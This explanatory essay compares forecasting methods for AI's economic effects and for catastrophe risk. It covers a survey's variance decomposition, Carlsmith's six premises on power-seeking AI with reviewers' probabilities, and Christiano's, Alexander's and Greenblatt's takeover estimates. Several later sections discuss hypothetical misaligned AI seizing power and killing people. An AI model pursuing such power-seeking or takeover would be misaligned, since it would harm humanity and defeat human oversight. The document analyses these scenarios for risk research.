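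In Wave 10, held in June and July 2026, the panel applied the same method to the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Experts also expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. The panel made similar conditional forecasts of economic growth.

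A reader who wants an overall forecast has to weight each scenario by its probability, but the first wave's figures of 28%, 49% and 23% are expected vote shares. Treating them as probabilities, and assuming that the risk under moderate progress is somewhere between the other two, gives an overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of between about 4% and 8%. However, an expert who answered 23% for "rapid" might have given rapid progress a probability of 4% or 38%, as the earlier table shows, which would change the overall risk.

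## Forecasting the economic effects of AI: separating the pace of progress from its consequences

Weighting scenarios by their probabilities works only if the same people have given both the probabilities and a forecast for each scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected both, though for growth and employment rather than catastrophe. Each participant forecast an outcome without assuming any scenario, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the same outcome under each scenario. With these answers, readers can distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about the effects of that improvement, much as F(T) and c separate the two in the formula for risk.

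### The participants and the questions

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Most results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

The scenarios closely follow those in LEAP, but the question about them is better because the answers are probabilities rather than vote shares. Participants gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. These are still forecasts of the panel's verdict, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title as the paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, leaves out the panel and reports a 14% chance that progress will match the rapid scenario.

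The question also displayed LEAP's average vote shares, which were about 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. A scenario's vote share is a poor guide to its chance of winning the vote, yet the economists gave "moderate" 47.4% on average, almost the same as its displayed share. That may be a coincidence, since their averages for slow (38.6%) and rapid (14.0%) differed considerably from the displayed shares.

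Every group's median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. The table gives the longer-range forecasts. Labour-force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2045–49: overall | Growth, 2045–49: if rapid | Participation, 2050: overall | Participation, 2050: if rapid |
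|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, experts expect growth of "around 4%" under rapid progress. This is the median for economists and AI experts combined, and it does not show the gap of almost two percentage points between the two groups.

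### What the overall forecasts hide

The economists appear to agree in their overall forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, with the middle half between 2% and 3%. Under rapid AI progress, the middle half of their forecasts ranges from 3% to 4.5%, while the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranges from 3.1% to 10%.

The superforecasters disagreed even more about labor force participation. The middle half of their overall forecasts for 2050 runs from 54% to 61%, but under rapid progress it runs from about 36% to 60%. Ten of them expected rapid progress to raise growth to at least 5% a year by 2030, and their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 30%. The median for the other 22 was 59%, so the combined median of 54.6% describes neither group well.

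These differences almost disappear from the overall forecasts because most people thought rapid progress unlikely. Suppose two people each give it a 10% chance and expect 2.4% growth otherwise. If one expects 3% growth under rapid progress and the other expects 8%, their overall forecasts are about 2.5% and 3%, a difference of half a percentage point instead of five.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts to measure where the disagreement lies. An invented example with two forecasters, G and H, shows how this works.

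| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Mean growth if progress is rapid | 8% | 4% |
| Mean growth otherwise | 2% | 2% |
| Overall mean growth | 2.6% | 2.6% |

G and H have the same overall forecast, although they disagree about both the pace of progress and its effects. Suppose each also has a standard deviation of one percentage point within each scenario, which is a variance of 1. Drawing from the pooled forecast means picking G or H at random, then drawing a result from that person's forecast.

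The first part is each person's own uncertainty within a scenario, which is 1 here.

The second part is disagreement about growth within a scenario. H thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as G does, so three-quarters of the draws with rapid progress come from H. Their pooled mean under rapid progress is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5%. G's forecast is three points from that mean and H's is one point from it, which gives a variance of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. Rapid progress has an average probability of 20%, so it contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. G and H agree about growth in the other scenario, so that scenario adds nothing.

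The third part is the variance from each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The pooled means for the two scenarios, 5% and 2%, are three points apart, so for someone who gives rapid progress a probability p, this variance is 3² × p × (1 − p). It is 0.81 for G and 1.89 for H, with an average of 1.35.

The fourth part is disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. The two probabilities, 10% and 30%, have a variance of 0.01 when written as 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying that by the squared gap, which is 9, gives 0.09. The four parts add up to 3.04, the variance of the pooled forecast.

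| Part of the variance | G and H | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 33% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 20% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 44% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed. Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about the probability of rapid progress. The pattern is similar for the other groups and outcomes. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance in the economists' forecasts, and disagreement about the pace of progress accounts for 0.2%.

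A social media thread about the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), attributed 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure combines the last two rows of the table. Only 0.3 percentage points of it are disagreement, and the rest is the economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

### Cunningham's contrary view

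Cunningham came to the opposite conclusion in a 2025 analysis of AI growth forecasts, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters mostly accept the same economic reasoning but assume very different levels of AI. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, traces the dispute over jobs to disagreement about both the pace of AI progress and how much barriers to adoption matter.

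Published estimates differ far more than the survey's medians do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth as high as 18% a year. The article's first explanation is that they disagree about which jobs AI can do. If that is right, Cunningham could be correct about the public debate even though the survey found otherwise among its participants.

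Both could be right, because disagreement about pace contributes in proportion to the square of the gap between growth under rapid progress and growth otherwise. For the economists' growth forecasts to 2030, that gap was only about one percentage point. If it were ten times as large and nothing else changed, disagreement about pace would contribute a hundred times as much, and more than disagreement about effects. People who all expect explosive growth from very capable AI would therefore disagree mainly about whether such AI is coming. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress.

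In LEAP's February 2026 wave, which used a shorter version of the survey, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study. But the median growth forecast up to 2030 was 2.5% in both. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to a scenario with one point more growth raises expected growth by only 0.1 points.

The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It combines slow and moderate progress into one case, so disagreement over which is more likely adds to the second part of the variance. This probably matters little for growth to 2030. The economists' median forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, and a rough calculation from the spread of their probabilities gives an effect of at most about 2% of the total variance.

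Two people can also read the same description of rapid progress and imagine different AI, from systems that barely meet it to systems that far exceed it. Karger and colleagues think these differences had little effect, because participants who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The problem is harder to dismiss for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. People who agree about 2030 may expect very different systems twenty years later, and the method attributes any resulting difference in their forecasts to economics. This could partly explain why the share attributed to disagreement about effects on participation rises from 11.6% for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050.

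### Do the answers add up?

Asking for every component lets researchers check a person's answers against each other. A person's overall mean must equal the average of their scenario means, weighted by the scenario probabilities. G's answers are consistent, because 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6.

The survey asked for medians, and a forecaster's overall median doesn't have to equal the weighted average of their medians for each scenario. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect growth of exactly 10% if it happens and exactly 2% otherwise. The weighted average is 3.6%, but the median is 2% because growth of 2% has an 80% chance, so an overall forecast of 2% would be consistent with their other answers.

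Karger and colleagues ran the weighted-average check, but with a very loose limit. They flagged an answer only if the weighted average differed from the overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. A person who forecast 2.5% growth would pass with any weighted average up to 15%. A person who forecast 60% participation could not fail, since the weighted average can't exceed 100%.

A second check had more effect. It required the overall median to lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians, as it must because one of the three scenarios has to happen. The researchers invited experts and superforecasters who failed this check to revise their answers, then excluded answers that still failed. They did not contact members of the public who failed. For growth to 2030, 66 of the 69 economists remained, but only 295 of the 401 members of the public did. The revisions and exclusions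 changed the group results only slightly. For example, they lowered the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

Readers can also try the calculation on the published group figures. The economists' medians for growth to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Their weighted average is 2.47%, close to the overall median of 2.5%. For participation in 2050, InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists scenario medians of 59.2%, 57.0% and 55.0%. Their weighted average is 57.6%, while the overall median is 58.3%. Neither result proves whether individual economists were consistent, because different people can supply each median.

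The variance calculation revealed another kind of inconsistency. Participants gave 10% and 90% quantiles for their overall forecast and for rapid progress, but not for the other two scenarios, so the researchers calculated the remaining uncertainty by subtraction. For some participants this gave a negative variance, which is impossible. For example, a person can't consistently give rapid progress a 20% chance, be 90% sure that it would push growth above 5%, and also be 90% sure that growth will stay below 4%. The first two answers already imply an 18% chance of growth above 5%.

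Karger and colleagues excluded such answers from the variance calculation. The excluded share of economists was 11% to 21% in their main text, depending on the question, but 6% to 16% in their detailed results. Among the public, the share reached 42%. Some of the people excluded may have held consistent beliefs that the fitted curves described badly.

### What the extra questions cost

The survey took an average of eight hours. The researchers offered experts $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 they contacted (3%) finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. This lowered the economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%, the figure used in headlines, and their growth forecast for the late 2040s from 4% to 3.5%. Both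 changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty.

LEAP's shorter version reached 231 experts by limiting the economic outcomes to growth, participation and wealth inequality. A risk survey could also be shortened by covering fewer outcomes, because the design works with just one, as long as respondents give several answers about it.

The scenario forecasts also can't establish how much of the difference in outcomes AI would cause. The economists' median forecasts for labour force participation in 2050 are 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. From this, the researchers estimate that AI would remove about 10 million people from the labour force. They accept in a footnote that the two scenarios would differ in other ways too. The same problem applied to forecaster D's lower risk for a late arrival.

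The survey's policy questions were closer to questions about cause and effect. Participants estimated how much each policy would change economic growth and labor force participation, ignoring the political conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. The median economist thought that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation by two percentage points by 2030. Participants in a survey about AI risk could similarly estimate how much a mandatory two-year delay would change the probability of catastrophe.

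### The same questions about catastrophe

To adapt the survey to risk, researchers could define one event, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and ask each person for its overall probability. They would then ask for the probability of each scenario and the probability of the event under each. Scenarios that end in 2030 would not cover the rest of the century, so it would be better to define the scenarios by when AGI arrives, including one in which it does not arrive before 2100.

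Suppose someone gives three scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and estimates the risk in them at 2%, 6% and 20%. Their overall risk must then be 0.6% + 3% + 4% = 7.6%. For a yes-or-no event, this holds exactly for each person, so the problem with medians arises only when someone combines the group's answers. If the same person directly estimated the overall risk at 20%, they would need to revise at least one of their answers.

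The variance method would need more care. When everyone gives an event a 5% chance, they don't disagree, but the pooled forecast still has a variance because the outcome is uncertain. Individual uncertainty will therefore make up most of the total variance for any unlikely event on which forecasters roughly agree. The informative comparison would be between the two kinds of disagreement.

The growth forecasts contain almost no information about extinction. Participants were told to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased, but the lowest quantile they gave was the 10th percentile. Someone who saw a 5% chance of this happening could correctly leave it out of all three quantiles.

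The finding about growth also does not show that disagreement about AI risk has the same source. In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. These could hold back growth for decades, but an AI that escaped human control might do great damage even if few businesses had adopted it. The 2023 project with sceptical and concerned forecasters provides better evidence, because the two groups gave nearly the same probability of very capable AI by 2100 but very different estimates of the risk. The pace of progress could matter much more for the risk of a catastrophe within ten years.

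## Estimates broken into steps: Carlsmith's report and later personal breakdowns

Some forecasters have split their estimates of catastrophe into parts and published each one. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a probability for each of six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines such a catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which need not involve extinction.

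### Six premises and their product

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

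| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
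| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise is a timeline claim, the equivalent of F(2070) for APS systems, and the other five together correspond to c. Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if the systems become feasible by 2070. That 8% still has a 2070 deadline, so it includes futures in which the technology becomes feasible in 2068, leaving only two years for the other five premises to come true. Carlsmith notes that his estimate would be higher for a later date, or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

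The report doesn't argue for the 65%, which Carlsmith based on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invited readers to substitute their own forecasts. Someone who accepts his other premises but gives APS systems a 95% chance by 2070 would get a risk of 7.5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Earlier timelines alone can't explain the increase, because raising the first premise to 100% would bring the product of the premises only to 7.9%. He must have raised a later premise or his allowance for scenarios outside the argument. Neither estimate is precise. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

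### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects twelve of the reviews, some added later. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

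Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, 21 of whom wrote reviews. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and made final forecasts in May 2023. The next table compares their medians with four individual reviews. The numbered columns correspond to the six premises, and the last column gives the overall risk each person or group stated.

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
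|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

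Wallace and the engineer are a real example of the contrast between forecasters A and B. Both put the total risk at 2%, but Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer is 90% sure that someone will. Dividing 2% by the probability each gives this first premise yields the risk if APS systems become feasible, which is about 20% for Wallace and about 2% for the engineer. News that they had become feasible would therefore alarm Wallace but hardly affect the engineer, who expects early accidents to teach people how to prevent very costly ones.

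The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined chance of 42%, compared with his 21%. But assuming those three hold, they gave the last three a combined chance of 0.5%, while he gave them 25%. Their low total therefore comes from doubts about the last three premises, not about whether the technology will arrive or alignment will be hard. They mostly expected people to prevent costly failures, or to stop them from growing into a complete loss of control.

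In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith writes that the 40% superforecasters gave the last premise is substantially a matter of ethics, which makes him less inclined to defer to them. Multiplying the estimates for the other premises gives a chance of the loss of power itself of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 5.4% for Carlsmith, a tenfold gap. Including the last premise widens the gap to about 25-fold. Carlsmith revised his own estimate only slightly after seeing their answers, because the written reviews had not persuaded him.

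In a separate set of questions, superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. If AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. This isn't directly comparable with their 1% estimate, which is unconditional and only covers the period to 2070.

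### Whether long chains push the total down

Several reviewers suspected that the format itself lowers estimates. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and it can happen in three ways.

People may not fully account for earlier premises when they estimate later ones. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with a 50% chance of each, and a catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the first failure is strong evidence that alignment is hard. Given the first failure, the chance of the second rises to 82%, and given both, the chance of the third rises to 89%.

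People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give a catastrophe that depends on six premises more than 53%, or one that depends on eleven more than 31%.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity even if the incentives to do so are weak, or less capable systems might seek power. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his 5% is a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, and would add one or two percentage points for such cases. Lifland put the risk from the six premises at 30% but the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

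Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also objected to the direction of the argument. He thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. He agreed that the risk is at least 5% but thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. He gave probabilities of 85% that the technology becomes feasible, 95% that alignment is then hard, and 95% that catastrophe follows, which multiply to 77%.

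Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022). He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid catastrophe up to some date. Reframing the question doesn't remove the bias, because a long chain of steps makes its final outcome look unlikely, whether that is catastrophe or safety. If a good future needs four successes and a forecaster cautiously gives each an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe comes out at 59%, which can exaggerate the danger.

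Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he had already settled on the six-premise version and deliberately kept his answers consistent with it, so he doubted the exercise did much to remove the bias.

The reviews provide better evidence that the format matters. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the median total they gave. Both gaps are in the direction the critics expected, but each has another possible explanation. Kokotajlo may have counted catastrophes outside the six premises, and the product of a group's medians can differ from the product of any member's answers. Good Judgment also asked each superforecaster whether the product of their own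 answers differed from their direct estimate, which is a more relevant comparison than one between medians.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". Restating the estimate this way is a useful check because it makes people consider the conclusion directly. Carlsmith replied that a direct estimate has its own weakness, since someone who never lists the steps may overlook how many of them have to go wrong.

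These comparisons show that the same people can give different totals in different formats, but not whether breaking a question into steps makes the answer more accurate. Researchers could test this on events due within a year by randomly assigning forecasters to give either a direct estimate or a chain of conditional ones, then scoring both groups. Even a clear result might not apply to a chain of unprecedented events spanning decades. The steps are still useful for locating a disagreement, as with Wallace and the engineer, even if nobody trusts the probability obtained by multiplying them.

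### Several probabilities on one card

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a card of questions about AI for people to fill in and share. He thought online discussions had come to focus too much on whether someone was a "doomer" or an "accelerationist", and hoped that specific claims and probabilities would improve them.

The card's milestone is "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Its questions include the chances that:

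- STEM+ AI will exist by 2035, and by 2100;
- AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its creation;
- they will actually do so within those ten years;
- the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months;
- governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably.

Other questions are whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time, whether a universe run by AI could be as good as one with people in it, and whether never building STEM+ AI would be a great tragedy.

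These answers can be combined. Someone who sees a 50% chance that STEM+ AI is created by 2035, and a 20% chance that AIs disempower humanity within ten years of its creation, sees a 10% chance that it is created by 2035 and leads to a takeover by 2045 at the latest. It also helps to ask separately whether AIs will be able to disempower humanity and whether they will do it. One respondent thought anything from 1% to 50% was reasonable for the first question but put the second below 1%, mainly because he thinks alignment is very easy. His low estimate therefore depends much more on how he expects AIs to behave than on limits to their power.

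Even short questions could be interpreted in more than one way. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 but only a 1% chance by 2100. One reader asked whether this was a contradiction, since a cumulative probability can't fall. Tang expected AI to help human scientists improve so much that it would no longer be better than the best of them. The milestone compares AI with people, so AI could pass it and later fall behind. Tang had in effect estimated the chance that STEM+ AI would exist in each year, not the chance that it would have appeared by then.

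Another respondent pointed out that the three-month question combines how fast AI gains power with whether it is misaligned. A low answer could come from someone who expects a slow takeover or someone who expects none.

### Takeover, death and other ways to lose the future

Paul Christiano published a breakdown of a different kind in 2023. After people misunderstood numbers he gave on a podcast, he listed separate estimates for events they tended to confuse. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

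| Event | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other mistakes such as a permanent dystopia |

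A journalist who asked for Christiano's p(doom) could have reported 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. In the table, most humans die in only half of his takeover scenarios (11% out of 22%), because he thinks AIs may care about people at least a little. He still counts the survivors' future as badly damaged, since they no longer control it.

Christiano mostly adds his components, whereas Carlsmith multiplies his. Adding another route to disaster raises the total, so this format avoids the bias that critics saw in long chains. The total can still be too high if someone counts the same future twice, or too low if a route is missing. In a reply to Christiano, one researcher gave 31% to doom, 36% to a future in which things turn out fine, and the remaining 33% to outcomes that fit none of his categories.

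These are overall estimates that account for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. In the comments on his post, Christiano said that if no one tried to avoid takeover, he would raise his probability of takeover by human-built AI from 15% to around 50%. The difference gives some idea of how much he expects prevention to help, though he admitted that "no effort" is hard to define.

He also warned that only the 15% was closely related to his job, and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another. The ten years in the table begin when powerful AI arrives, and he gave no date for that, so a reader can't work out his estimate of the risk by 2040.

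### Dates for the stages after AGI

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) breaks its forecast into stages and gives dates for each. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander, a blogger and one of the writers of *AI 2027*, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long several later developments will take.

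| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

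The table shows that he expects AI to exceed human geniuses before it has taken over half of office work, so on his view a slow change in the job market would not be good evidence that superhuman AI is far away.

The last row, which he calls the point of no return, matters most for risk. His median date for it isn't necessarily 2044, the sum of 2034 and the median gap of ten years, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians, as Lifland's forecasts showed. His modal scenario has AGI in 2031 and the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

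Alexander gives a 20% chance that, at the current level of safety work, the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encourage. If those AIs don't eliminate people, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a terrible regime that controls the AI. His total for both kinds of disaster is therefore 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%), but the number he calls his p(doom) is 20%.

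He explains why he has kept that number. He sees a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. A simple calculation would cut his 20% to 12%, but he rejects it because a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, and because it mostly delays the danger, while his p(doom) has no deadline. His real figure might be a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below once he allows for the chance of one, but he rounds both to 20%, partly because overly precise numbers annoy people. He admits he may also be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. A pause lasting decades would make a large difference to the risk over the next fifteen years, but his 20% does not show this.

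### One forecaster at 35% and 9%

The choice of event can matter as much when a forecaster does state a deadline. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards.

Greenblatt had worked through that question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of living people to die. He thinks many would survive mainly because keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a tiny wish to preserve them might be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish, or of a deal with someone else who cares about humans, at about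 85%.

Greenblatt still puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%, for instance because the AIs boil the oceans and have no interest in saving people. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want humans dead. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of doing so. Together these put the chance of extinction at a little under 25%. One reader began with a very different estimate, a chance of no more than 10% to 15% that AIs would care about humans even a little, which would make extinction much more likely.

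Combining Shlegeris's 35% with Greenblatt's estimates gives three possible answers to the question of how likely doom is:

- 35% for an AI takeover within ten years;
- about 17.5% for the expected share of people who die because of such a takeover;
- about 9% for human extinction because of it.

The last two are inferences, since Shlegeris said only that he mostly agreed. The 9% also covers a much longer period than the 35%, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years. He expects most of the deaths within a few years but says the last people could survive much longer. A headline giving a 9% chance of extinction within ten years would therefore be wrong, even though it combined two accurate quotations.

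### Eleven claims and three adjustments

Readers can most easily see how much each step matters when they can recalculate the estimate themselves. In June 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum estimated a 2.76% chance that AI will doom humanity by 2040. The contributor started with eleven claims that the debate host Liron Shapira uses to classify objections to AI doom, and gave a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness, 50% that AI won't try to conquer the universe and 20% that people can align superintelligence. Two claims got no probability because one repeated another claim and the other was mostly irrelevant.

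The other nine claims don't form a single chain. One of them is that people will live in peace once they have aligned superintelligence. Multiplying the chances that each of the nine is false gives 3.7%, but this requires people both to fail to align superintelligence and to fail to live in peace after aligning it. The contributor used a flow chart instead and got 30.63%.

The fall to 2.76% came from three adjustments for outside evidence. The contributor multiplied the estimate by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters consider the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments act as if the danger is manageable. Together, the adjustments divide the estimate by about eleven, so they affect it more than any of the original claims does.

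The contributor called these numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how likely a piece of evidence is if the event will happen, divided by how likely it is if the event won't. It should multiply the odds, but the contributor multiplied the probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the three factors gives 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The mistake is modest here but would be serious for a pessimist. One reader noticed that the contributor's method can never produce more than 9%, whatever the flow chart gives. Applied correctly, the same factors would reduce a 99% estimate only to 90%.

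The strongest adjustment also relied on a misunderstanding. The contributor cited 0.12% as the superforecasters' view, but that was the median among the sceptics in the 2023 debate project, whom the organisers had chosen for their low estimates. Superforecasters in the full tournament gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, so a fairer sample would still have supported a large reduction.

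The contributor believed before starting that the risk was between 1% and 5%, and a reader suspected that the factors might have been different if the flow chart had given another result. Because the post lists the factors separately, people who disagree can replace them. A government official advised ignoring the evidence from officials because, in the official's experience, they know much less about emerging risks than the post assumed. Removing the whole factor for developers and governments raises the corrected estimate from 3.8% to 6.2%.
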